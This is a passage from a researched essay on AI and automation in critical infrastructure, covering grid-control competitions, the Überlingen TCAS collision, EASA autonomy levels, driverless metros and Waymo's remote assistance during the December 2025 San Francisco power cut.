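Much of an operator's work allows more time. A transmission line can usually carry somewhat more power than its limit for several minutes, so operators have time to find a remedy. A cheap one is to rearrange the connections inside a substation so that the power takes a different route. Lines, generators and customers connect to conductors in the substation called busbars. If there are two busbars and n connections, there are 2^(n−1) ways to divide the connections between them. Ten connections allow 512 arrangements, and a national grid has hundreds of substations. Operators know some good arrangements from experience but cannot search through all of them.

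In 2019 the French grid company RTE started a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network to find out whether AI could run a grid. Entrants wrote software agents to operate a simulated grid, many of them trained by reinforcement learning like the controller at Yokkaichi. The agents could switch lines, rearrange substations and change the output of generators while demand varied and lines failed. In 2020 a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both parts of the competition held at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. In a 2021 competition, an agent also earned points if it warned a human operator before it lost control of the grid. The number of warnings was limited, so an agent could not protect its score by sounding the alarm all the time.

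These competitions showed that trained agents could find useful switching actions in a simulation, but they showed very little about events like the Iberian blackout. The simulation advanced in five-minute steps, so an agent could have acted at most once during the 84 seconds. It also calculated a steady state at each step, which cannot represent a voltage cascade that develops in seconds.

AI4REALNET, a European research project that began in 2023, continues this work for power grids, railways and air traffic. It uses simulators to compare AI that advises operators, AI that learns alongside them and AI that acts alone. Grid companies have also built tools for their own staff. TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid, developed GridOptions to propose switching plans to relieve overloaded lines the next day. In 2025 the operator of California's grid announced a pilot of Genie, which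 uses generative AI to analyse equipment outage reports.

None of these competition agents or assistants is authorized to control a live transmission grid on its own. Genie works on documents, and GridOptions proposes plans that an operator decides whether to use. The operator has time to check a plan against other tools, including conventional software that calculates whether the grid would survive the loss of another line. The check helps only if operators keep doing it, and automation bias is a reason to doubt that all of them will.

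RTE has given closed-loop authority to a more limited kind of software. Its zone controllers, known as NAZA, can reduce wind and solar output in a small part of the grid to relieve an overloaded line, without an operator approving each action. They calculate their actions from a model of that zone rather than learning them by trial and error, so engineers can examine the model and the limits in advance, much as they do with relay settings. Each controller acts only in its own zone, so a mistake would affect that zone before it could spread to the rest of the country.

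## Air traffic: the Überlingen collision and the rule that pilots follow the machine

Unlike RTE's zone controllers, which send commands directly to wind and solar plants, an airliner's collision avoidance system gives its commands to pilots, who may be hearing a different instruction from an air traffic controller at the same moment. This happened to a Russian crew near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance, on 1 July 2002. They followed the controller, and 71 people died in the collision. Pilots must now follow the system instead, but it issues commands only in the last half-minute or so before a possible collision. Until then, people still plan the traffic and keep aircraft apart.

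### How TCAS works

Controllers use radar and radio to keep aircraft apart. Over Überlingen, aircraft normally had to be at least 5 nautical miles (NM), or about 9 kilometres, apart horizontally or at least 1,000 feet (300 metres) apart vertically. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an onboard computer that steps in when this separation fails. Work on such systems began after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, according to *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011), published by the American aviation regulator, the FAA.

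TCAS needs no equipment on the ground. It sends radio interrogations to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply automatically with their altitude. The delay before a reply gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives the bearing. From several replies the computer works out how fast the distance is shrinking, and then how much time is left:

τ = r / v

Here r is the distance between the aircraft, v is their closing speed and τ is the time to their closest approach. Time is a better guide than distance because an aircraft may take many minutes to close a 5 NM gap with a slightly slower one ahead, but only half a minute if the two are flying towards each other.

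At high altitude, TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before the closest approach, so that the pilots look for the other aircraft. At about 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, which is a command to climb or descend. At Überlingen the two aircraft were closing at about 718 knots. The first warning came when they were 9.94 NM apart, with 50 seconds left, and the commands came at 7.11 NM, with 36 seconds left.

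If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate over a data link so that one crew receives a climb command and the other a descend command. The pilots should react within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. Over the remaining half-minute each aircraft climbs or descends about 700 feet, so if both crews comply, the aircraft would pass roughly 1,400 feet apart.

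TCAS gathers the information, analyses it and chooses the action. In 2002 pilots still had to carry out the action by hand, and they could refuse.

### One controller and two screens

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident bureau, the BFU, reconstructs the night in detail. The Swiss company Skyguide controlled this part of German airspace from Zurich. It had two controllers on the night shift, but one went to rest in a lounge at about 21:15. (All times here are in UTC, two hours behind local time.) Managers had known about this habit for years and tolerated it. The remaining controller had to plan the traffic, control it by radar and take on some of the supervisor's duties. An assistant stayed with him but had no authority to direct aircraft.

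Technicians were also changing the boundaries of the airspace sectors that night, and much of the controller's equipment was affected.

| Equipment | State | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Main radar computer | Cut off from the controller's screens | No automatic matching of radar targets to flight plans; minimum separation raised to 7 NM |
| Visual conflict alert | Unavailable | No warning about two and a half minutes before the collision |
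| Audible conflict alert | Working | Sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it |
| Main telephone lines | Switched off at 21:23, available again at 21:34:37 | Neighbouring centres could not get through, and nobody told the controller when the lines were back |
| Backup telephone | Faulty | Seven failed attempts to call Friedrichshafen airport |

The controller did not know that the visual alert was missing, and nothing on his screen indicated it. FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio made a similar mistake a year later, when their alarm system failed and they took the absence of alarms to mean that all was well.

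A delayed Airbus then approached Friedrichshafen. To handle it, the controller had to roll his chair to a second workstation with its own screen and radio frequency. The telephone faults kept him there longer than he had intended. Skyguide had put extra staff in the control room to help during the technical work, but he did not know why they were there.

The BFU attributed the accident only partly to the equipment. It considered the reduced radar service good enough for safe operation, and thought that one controller could in principle have managed three aircraft. But the controller was working alone, so nobody else could catch a mistake. He had also been working alone in May 2001, when he let two aircraft get too close. Skyguide responded to that incident by adding a distance scale to the radar screens, but did not change the staffing.

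### The last two minutes

A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying north from Bergamo to Brussels, and a Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people on board was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona. The Tupolev's crew first called Zurich at 21:30:11 and reported that they were at 36,000 feet. The Boeing had reached the same level 21 seconds earlier. The aircraft were 64 nautical miles apart, on paths that crossed at a right angle, and the controller did not notice the conflict.

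A conflict alert went off at 21:33:24 in a neighbouring control centre in Karlsruhe. Controllers there tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. The rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller before intervening outside their own area, so they had no authority over the aircraft. The BFU accepted that a general call on the emergency frequency would probably have caused confusion without preventing the collision.

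The Zurich controller needed, by 21:33:49, to tell the Tupolev's crew to descend in order to keep the prescribed separation, but he did so a minute after that.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | As he finishes, TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Both crews start to descend |
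| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction more urgently |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not hear them |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev, a copilot with no assigned duties on the flight said TCAS was commanding a climb. The instructor, who was in command, answered that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot at the controls briefly eased the descent, possibly because of the climb command, though the investigators thought he was only correcting his rate of descent. The controller then called a second time, which ended the discussion. He also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left, and the instructor searched the wrong part of the sky.

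The crew had reasonable grounds to trust the controller. He had spoken first, he evidently knew about the other aircraft, and they were already descending when TCAS gave the opposite instruction. The BFU assumed that they would have followed TCAS if he had not instructed them first. They also had little practice with TCAS, because Russia did not require it on domestic flights and their airline had no simulator equipped with it.

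The controller saw the Tupolev begin to descend, considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus. Even if he had kept watching, he would not have seen the Boeing's descent clearly until 21:35:24, because his screen updated only every 12 seconds. TCAS did not transmit its commands to the ground, so when he repeated his instruction, he could not have known that it contradicted a command TCAS had given seven seconds earlier.

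### Rules that pointed both ways

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, did have a text against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS command, but it was in an attachment to a volume of mostly technical specifications. ICAO's operating procedures, where pilots would expect to find such a rule, left them free to use their "best judgement and full authority". None of ICAO's texts covered a controller and TCAS giving opposite instructions at the same time.

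The Tupolev's flight manual had the same flaw. One passage prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS command, while another described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional instrument. The manufacturer called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could easily take to mean that the controller came first. A leaflet from the European aviation authorities contained a plain rule that pilots should follow TCAS if it conflicts with the controller, but the leaflet had no legal force for either airline.

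Once a crew reported a TCAS manoeuvre, the controller was supposed to leave the aircraft's path alone until the conflict was over. This procedure relied on a voice message at the busiest moment of the flight. It took the Boeing's crew 23 seconds to report their descent, because the copilot had gone to the lavatory, so the captain flew alone at first, and the controller and the Tupolev's crew were using the frequency.

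Skyguide accepted the criticism of its controller training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four of its managers, who had arranged the night shift, of negligent homicide, even though a machine had taken part in the decision.

### What changed afterwards

In late 2003 ICAO rewrote its procedures so that pilots must follow a TCAS command even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. EU Regulation 1332/2011 has the same rule. Both make an exception where obeying would endanger the aircraft, for example by flying it into the ground.

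In January 2001 two Japan Airlines jets had narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's mistaken order to descend instead of a TCAS command to climb. That near miss had alerted the authorities to the fault some eighteen months before the disaster, as the one at Davis-Besse had before Three Mile Island.

Engineers also changed the software. The version of TCAS on both aircraft could already reverse its commands, but only under strict conditions meant to stop it from switching back and forth. One condition required the aircraft to have swapped vertical positions and be more than 100 feet apart vertically. The Boeing and the Tupolev descended at almost the same altitude, so they never met this condition. Engineers had developed better reversal logic before the accident. When the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol simulated the encounter with it, the software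 issued a reversal that would have kept the aircraft apart, provided that the Boeing's crew obeyed.

Regulators approved the standard for version 7.1, which includes the improved logic, in June 2008. In effect, the software now allows for a crew that does the opposite of what it is told. *TCAS II version 7.1*, an article from the aviation safety site SKYbrary, notes that crews do not need to know about the change because they follow whatever command they receive.

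Not every crew obeyed the written rule that TCAS takes priority over the controller. Squawk7777 (2013), a post on a pilots' forum, reproduces an Aviation Herald item about two aircraft that came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 NM horizontally near Bern in June 2011. Swiss investigators found that one crew had followed TCAS at first and then switched to the controller's instructions. The post is second-hand, but the behaviour it describes closely resembles what happened at Überlingen in 2002.

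In 2009 Airbus gained approval for an A380 autopilot that flies the TCAS command itself, so the pilots no longer have to respond manually, though they can disconnect it. Airbus later offered the function on other models. When the autopilot flies the avoidance manoeuvre, the manoeuvre is an autonomous decision by the definition used for the level controller at Texas City, and the pilots move from in the loop to on the loop. They lost little discretion, because the rules already obliged them to follow TCAS commands. The change mainly removes the risk that they react late or move the controls the wrong way.

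### What the collision is evidence for

Eurocontrol's simulation showed that the first TCAS commands would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them. But the controller's instruction would also have worked if the Boeing had carried no TCAS and stayed level at 36,000 feet. The aircraft collided about 1,100 feet below that altitude, so the Tupolev would have passed beneath the Boeing.

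| Tupolev | Boeing | Approximate result |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the controller and descends | Has no TCAS and stays level | 1,100 feet apart |
| Follows TCAS and climbs | Follows TCAS and descends | 1,400 feet apart |
| Follows the controller and descends | Follows TCAS and descends | Collision |

Both crews would probably have avoided the collision if they had obeyed only the controller or only the collision-avoidance system. Having both made things worse because nobody had settled which took priority. A human override can reduce safety when a machine has coordinated several parties, since one of them cannot abandon the plan without endangering the rest. Defenders of human oversight often assume that an override can only add safety, which is true for a valve on a single column, where switching off the AI returns the plant to its old controls.

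There are good reasons to rank TCAS above the controller, although the reverse order would also have removed the contradiction. TCAS issues commands only after normal separation has broken down, which usually means that the controller has missed something or is overloaded. It recalculates every second and can coordinate both crews at once, while a controller has to speak to them in turn. According to the BFU, pilots have no better basis for a decision in these seconds than TCAS. The argument from speed holds here as it did for the Iberian cascade, but only for the end of the encounter, because the controller had more than three and a half minutes after the Tupolev's first call to give a timely instruction.

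The task also suits a machine unusually well. TCAS uses only a few quantities (distance, bearing, altitude and their rates of change) and chooses only among vertical manoeuvres, so its developers could run millions of simulated encounters. They were more cautious with real flights. In 1982 Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours with its displays hidden from the pilots. Its pilots first saw and acted on the commands in 1987, during another 1,200 hours of flying. The Yokkaichi team took similar steps with their column.

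Even so, TCAS is sometimes wrong. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it depends on the altitude that the other aircraft reports. According to the FAA, safety studies found that TCAS would cause some near-collisions but reduce the total by more than 90%. Very rarely, therefore, a pilot who obeys it will fly into danger. The rule is still justified because pilots cannot recognise those cases in time, and those who try will sometimes disobey a correct command.

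The failure at Überlingen began with planning, which no machine there was doing. The controller lacked a colleague and a working alert, neither of which would have taken a decision away from him. The collision therefore does not show that machines should have priority over controllers in general.

### Planning and separating traffic

Controllers normally plan much further ahead than TCAS does. Before an aircraft arrives, a planning controller checks whether its expected route will bring it too close to others. The radar controller then assigns headings, levels and speeds. A pilot may ask to avoid a storm, an airport may close, or an aircraft may need to land at once with a sick passenger. Each change can create a new conflict several minutes later, sometimes in neighbouring airspace.

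This work usually leaves time for a person to approve decisions, so speed is no reason to automate it. People do the work now, but that does not show that they do it better than machines would. Trials have to settle that question, and most have taken place in simulators.

NATS, the company that controls most British air traffic, started Project Bluebird in 2021 with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The researchers built a digital twin, a simulation of part of the airspace over England that uses records of real flights and represents uncertainty about how each aircraft will climb, descend and turn. AI agents give instructions to the simulated aircraft, and people can control the same traffic for comparison. The project's stated goals included shadow trials, in which an agent receives live traffic data and works out instructions without sending them to pilots.

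Shadow trials are a sensible next step, but they have a built-in limit. Once the agent's instruction differs from the controller's, the aircraft follow the controller, so researchers can only learn where the agent's plan would have led by simulating it. The simulator will be least reliable for rare events, such as a crew that misunderstands an instruction or receives a TCAS command that the agent does not know about.

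SESAR, the European Union's research programme for air traffic management, puts more of its effort into assistants. Its JARVIS project, which began in 2023, has developed digital assistants for controllers, pilots and airport staff. In its long-term plan, SESAR expects much higher levels of automation by 2045. Bluebird and JARVIS provide evidence that AI can produce plausible instructions and useful advice, but they do not yet show how often an AI controller in charge of live traffic would let two aircraft get too close.

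People who supervise such a system would also have a harder job than the phrase "on the loop" suggests. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three increasingly demanding tasks: taking over when the AI fails, catching its errors, and performing better together with it than either could alone. Even the first requires the person to know the current situation. A controller who had watched an agent direct twenty aircraft would need to know where each was going and why before changing anything. The paper also warns that badly designed oversight can leave people with responsibility but no real ability to prevent harm. The Zurich controller was close to that position for the last 36 seconds before the collision, although he was not supervising the machine.

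### Where EASA's levels stop

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much authority it leaves to people. Its 2024 concept paper defines three levels, each with two parts.

| Level | What the AI does | The person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers and analyses information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the person choose an action | Full |
| 2A | Carries out tasks under the person's direction | Full |
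| 2B | Decides and acts as a partner, under supervision | Partial, with the power to override |
| 3A | Decides and acts largely by itself | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

The first level covers the first three of Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages. It would include a conflict alert or an assistant that proposes a new heading. An agent that sent routine instructions to aircraft while a controller watched would be at level 2B.

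In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI in aviation, which covers levels 1 and 2 but not level 3. An air traffic company could use it to seek approval for an assistant, and perhaps for a supervised agent, but not for an AI that controls a sector by itself. The exclusion reflects what EASA is ready to assess rather than a finding that level 3 would be unsafe, and the agency could extend the proposal later.

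TCAS falls outside this scheme because engineers wrote all its rules instead of training it on data. An autopilot that flies a TCAS command already has about as much freedom as EASA's proposal would give any learning system. The difference in treatment is defensible, since investigators could trace each command at Überlingen to a known condition in the logic and explain why TCAS did not reverse them. They might not be able to do this with a large neural network.

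The power to override at level 2B may be enough to give the controller final authority within one sector. When other sectors are involved, an override has to reach every system and crew that relied on the cancelled instruction, and they need time to respond. Suppose an AI agent has arranged with the neighbouring sector for one aircraft to climb and another to stay low, and the controller cancels the climb. If the neighbour's system keeps working from the old plan, two authorities are again directing the same traffic. A similar conflict arose in 2002, when the Tupolev's crew abandoned their half of a coordinated manoeuvre while the Boeing's crew continued with the other half.

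## Robotaxis and driverless metros: people on call in a remote control centre

The controller in Zurich could not attend to two workstations at once. Companies that run driverless vehicles plan around this human limit. Each vehicle makes its own driving decisions, and a few people in a remote control centre help whichever vehicle needs them. Metros have worked this way for more than forty years, and robotaxis, which are driverless taxis on ordinary streets, use a similar arrangement. It depends on vehicles needing help at different times, but in December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco left hundreds of robotaxis needing help at once.

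### Metros without drivers

The Port Island line in Kobe, Japan, opened in 1981 without drivers, and the metro in Lille, France, followed in 1983. In 2012, Paris finished converting its oldest line, which dates from 1900, to driverless trains. On these lines, software starts and stops the trains, opens the doors and keeps the trains apart, while staff in a control centre watch the whole line.

The enclosed track makes this possible. A train cannot steer and meets no cross traffic, and the control system reserves a stretch of track for it that no other train may enter. The minimum length of that stretch comes from the braking distance:

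d = v² / (2a)

Here v is the train's speed and a is its rate of braking. A train at 80 km/h, or about 22 metres a second, that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs about 250 metres to stop. The system adds a margin and keeps the next train at least that far behind, so nobody on board has to watch for the train ahead. Many lines also have platform doors that keep people off the track, and others have sensors that stop trains when something falls onto it. As with a reactor that cools itself, the design removes many of the decisions a driver would otherwise face.

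Staff deal with most of what remains. If a door fails to lock, the train will not leave, and someone has to look at the cameras, try the door again or send a colleague to take it out of use. After an intrusion alarm, a person usually checks the track before trains restart. An evacuation between stations takes the most work, because staff have to calm the passengers, cut the power to the rails, stop other trains and guide people along the track. They may also have to decide whether a smoking train should stop at once or continue to the next station, where people can get out more easily.

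These tasks are rare, so staff get little practice at them. In May 2021 two trains collided on a driverless line in Kuala Lumpur, injuring more than 200 people. One was an empty train that a driver was operating manually after a fault, and the Malaysian government's inquiry found that he had driven it in the wrong direction. The accident shows that manual operation can be the most dangerous part of an automatic railway, but not that people should never take over, since someone had to move the faulty train.

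### Giving advice and driving from a distance

A robotaxi shares the street with cyclists, roadworks and police officers giving hand signals, whereas a driverless metro has a reserved track. Sometimes the robotaxi's software cannot determine how to proceed, and a remote worker can then help in one of two ways.

In remote driving, the worker steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle through a data link. In remote assistance, the worker answers a question or suggests a path, and the vehicle's software keeps control. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries in the United States, replied that its vehicles act on a suggestion only when they can find a safe way to do so. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, described a similar system in its reply and gave the example of a car that delayed taking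 a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. Its staff can take control only when the car is almost stationary, and cannot drive it faster than 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but had never used it outside training.

Delays in the data link matter much more for remote driving than for remote assistance. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office that followed the letters, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those in the Philippines. Neither delay would make much difference when a stationary car needs an answer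 within a few seconds.

Waymo's assistants wait in a pool, answer one car's request and return to the pool. They do not watch particular cars, so they are out of the loop for nearly all of a trip. If a car stops and waits for permission to continue, an assistant is in the loop until the answer arrives. The car's software determines when to request help, so nobody is on the loop to notice a mistake the software has missed.

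In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, rejects the industry's distinction between remote assistants and remote drivers. He argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that the real question is whether the car and its assistant are safe enough together. Calling an assistant a driver blurs a real difference in who controls the brakes, but he is right that the car and assistant should be judged together. Waymo claims 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over its first 127 million miles. Even if that figure is sound, it doesn't show how safe the cars would be without people to ask for help.

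### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes a car sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer.

Waymo (2026) gave its account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the passenger service. Traffic lights began to fail at about noon, and the company saw no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal and answers took longer. Some cars waited at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and began to park its cars or call them back.

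The city's records suggest that trouble started sooner. According to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for other crews. Emergency dispatchers began calling the company's hotline at around 3 p.m. They made 31 calls, one of which lasted 53 minutes, and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another blocked a fire crew on its way to a second fire, and others held up buses and trams.

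Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo suspended the service. The suspension stopped new trips, but cars already in the area still had to get off the streets, and the traffic lights were out at many junctions on their way.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Waymo cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. | 829 |
| Dark traffic lights crossed that day | More than 7,000 |
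| Stops of two minutes or more | 1,593 |
| Cars that people had to retrieve | At least 63 |

The number of crossings comes from Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and the number of retrievals from a city hearing described by SFCTA (2026), San Francisco's transport planning authority. The count of 1,593 stops overstates the effect of the dark traffic lights, because it includes cars caught in ordinary traffic, and more than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The count also leaves out how long the cars stood still, which is what an ambulance driver would most want to know. Waymo declined to give that figure at the hearing.

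The power cut also made it harder for the cars to get help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out mobile phone networks, which carry the cars' requests for help. A Waymo spokesperson quoted in LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* blamed some of the delays on local connectivity. Waymo's facilities also lost power, so the company had started returning cars to the depot at about 3 p.m.

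For a single car, stopping is usually close to a safe state, but hundreds of cars stopped in traffic lanes can block a city's emergency services. The Spanish solar plants similarly each protected themselves by disconnecting, which left the grid worse off. The cars also blocked one another. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, describes six Waymos blocking one junction and seven blocking a road elsewhere. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that someone may have to free such cars in a particular order. Assistants who each deal with one car at a time may not see that order.

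### Why the reserve ran out

Waymo told Markey in February 2026 that it had more than 3,000 vehicles and about 70 assistants on duty at any time. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, although some vehicles are always parked or charging. The fleet was providing 400,000 trips a week, or about 34 for every hour an assistant was on duty. By September the fleet had grown to more than 4,000 vehicles, according to RTTNews' *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026). If Waymo still had 70 assistants on duty, that would be about 57 vehicles per assistant. Waymo treats its actual ratio as confidential, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff help.

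With a ratio like this, assistants can easily keep up on a normal day but be overwhelmed in an emergency. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 vehicles has 20 assistants, each vehicle asks for help once an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The requests add up to 500 minutes of work an hour, which keeps about eight assistants busy on average. If the vehicles ask independently of one another, all 20 assistants will be busy less than 0.1 per cent of the time, so nearly every vehicle gets an immediate answer.

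Suppose the traffic lights fail everywhere and all 1,000 vehicles send a request at once. Twenty assistants can answer 40 requests a minute, so the last vehicle waits 25 minutes. Answering every request within one minute would take 500 assistants.

The queue may not clear even then, because each vehicle soon reaches another dark junction. If each vehicle drives for five minutes between requests and operators answer 40 requests a minute, only about 200 vehicles can be moving at any time. The other 800 wait in the street, each for about 20 minutes for every five it drives.

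| Illustrative fleet of 1,000 vehicles | Requests per minute if nobody waits | Assistants needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|
| Normal day, one request an hour | 17 | 9 |
| Power cut, a request at every dark junction | 200 | 100 |
| Power cut, a request at one dark junction in ten | 20 | 10 |

The calculation for a normal day, like the one for a reactor's four protection channels, holds only if no single event affects everything at once. A larger fleet makes random variation easier to absorb, but it doesn't help when many problems have the same cause.

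### More people or more autonomy

Waymo mostly chose more autonomy. It can now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context, so they make fewer requests. The company also gets an alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution when its service was new, and was now adapting them to a larger fleet.

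Having the cars request help less often seems the right remedy for the unlit traffic lights. Their requests were nearly identical, so it makes little sense for dozens of people to answer thousands of them. In the illustrative fleet, 20 assistants can handle the demand if cars request help at one junction in ten. Answering every request would take another 80 people, who would have nothing to do on most days.

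Whether the change is safe depends on how often an assistant correctly answered "no". If that almost never happened, the confirmations caused delay for little benefit. If it happened at one junction in a hundred, 7,000 crossings without a check could include up to 70 bad ones. Waymo has not published this figure, which would be better evidence than the number of successful crossings because it would show how often the human check prevented a bad crossing.

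The cars also need a sensible way to act when no answer comes. Aurora says its lorries must stay safe if an assistant fails to respond for any reason, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars can pull over if they lose their connection, but its filing describes cars that waited for answers at traffic lights that had lost power. A time limit after which the cars looked for somewhere to park would have helped some of them, though perhaps not those already surrounded by traffic. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says it offers fewer rides when its remote staff become too busy. That limits the demand for help if the company acts early, but it does not clear cars that are already stuck.

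Making the cars more autonomous would not have got the hotline answered or a stranded car towed. At the hearing, city supervisor Bilal Mahmood called on Waymo to expand its staff and to be able to add many more people in an emergency, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Waymo said it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a way to prioritise the most urgent problems, but would not say when it would increase its capacity. In the meantime, the city was making up for some of the missing staff, with police officers and firefighters moving several of the cars themselves.

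Later events suggest that Waymo has dealt with only one of the causes that can strand many cars at once. On 4 July 2026 about a dozen of its cars got stuck in San Francisco among crowds and closed roads after a fireworks display. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that some ran out of battery and that tow trucks had to remove several. When heavy rain flooded some streets in November, Waymos blocked intersections again and the company paused its service in the city.

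Floods also show why making the cars less cautious would not work in every situation. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Stopping at every puddle blocks the street, but a less cautious car may drive into deep water. A remote assistant may not be able to judge the depth through the car's cameras either.

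### When the car does not ask

Remote assistance can help only if the software detects that something is wrong. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, the software in a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, failed to do so. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

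A later technical investigation found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic is a reasonable response to a minor side impact, so the car carried out this normal safety manoeuvre when the only safe action was to stay still. A human driver who had felt the impact would very probably have got out to look.

No remote worker stopped the car in time, and it is hard to see how one could have. Even at walking pace, a car covers 20 feet in about five seconds, and in that time a person would have had to receive the video, understand it and send a command, without any request from the car. The better remedy is for the car to stay where it is after hitting a person until someone has checked that it can move, because waiting does little harm at that point. Waymo told Markey that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision with or without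 confirmation from its staff, which is safe only if the cars can reliably tell when someone is underneath.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) took away Cruise's permit to operate without drivers, after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. Cruise never got the permit back, and General Motors abandoned the robotaxi service.

The opposite failure has also occurred. According to Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Companies describe the software's ability to reject bad advice as a safeguard. This safeguard works when the car can detect the danger itself, as with the cyclist, but much less well when the advice concerns something the software could not determine with confidence.

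### What regulators require of remote staff

According to Markey's office, the United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) summarises the rules that California adopted on 28 April 2026. Remote drivers and remote assistants both need training and a valid driving licence, which may be foreign. Both must be able to immobilise the vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from emergency services. Among remote drivers, only those of heavy lorries have limits on their working hours.

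Since 1 July companies have had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know the vehicle's situation. Companies must also report each time a vehicle gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it, including how long it was stuck and whether others from the same fleet were stuck too. These reports should reveal failures that affect several vehicles at once, which the DMV previously learned about from news reports and social media. But companies would not have to report a car that waits 20 minutes for an answer and then drives on by itself.

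The Assembly's summary mentions no minimum number of assistants per vehicle and no time limit for responding to the vehicles themselves. A fixed ratio would be a poor safeguard against a power cut. San Francisco asked instead for emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and for exercises to test them, some on the road. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman similarly argued that regulators should require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. A useful exercise would remove the lights, the mobile network and most of the remote staff at the same time, and measure how long the fleet took to clear the streets.

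The DMV can now also limit a company's fleet size or the places, speeds and weather in which its cars may drive, whereas before it could only suspend a permit or do nothing. In August the CPUC allowed Waymo to expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). In November the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after incidents that included three of its cars entering a construction zone. Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* (2026) reports that the ban will last until the company shows it has corrected the problem.

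## Emergency dispatch: allocating ambulances, and the ethical case for human decisions

A backlog among Waymo's remote assistants left cars waiting in the street, but a backlog in an ambulance control room leaves sick people waiting. The room's dispatchers judge how serious each call is, usually by asking the caller set questions, and pick a crew based on where the ambulances are and what they are doing. If there are more patients than free ambulances, they also decide who waits.

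Software can be right or wrong about whether a patient's heart has stopped or which ambulance is nearest. Deciding which patient should wait is harder, because even a perfect forecast doesn't settle whose needs should come first.

### Who waits

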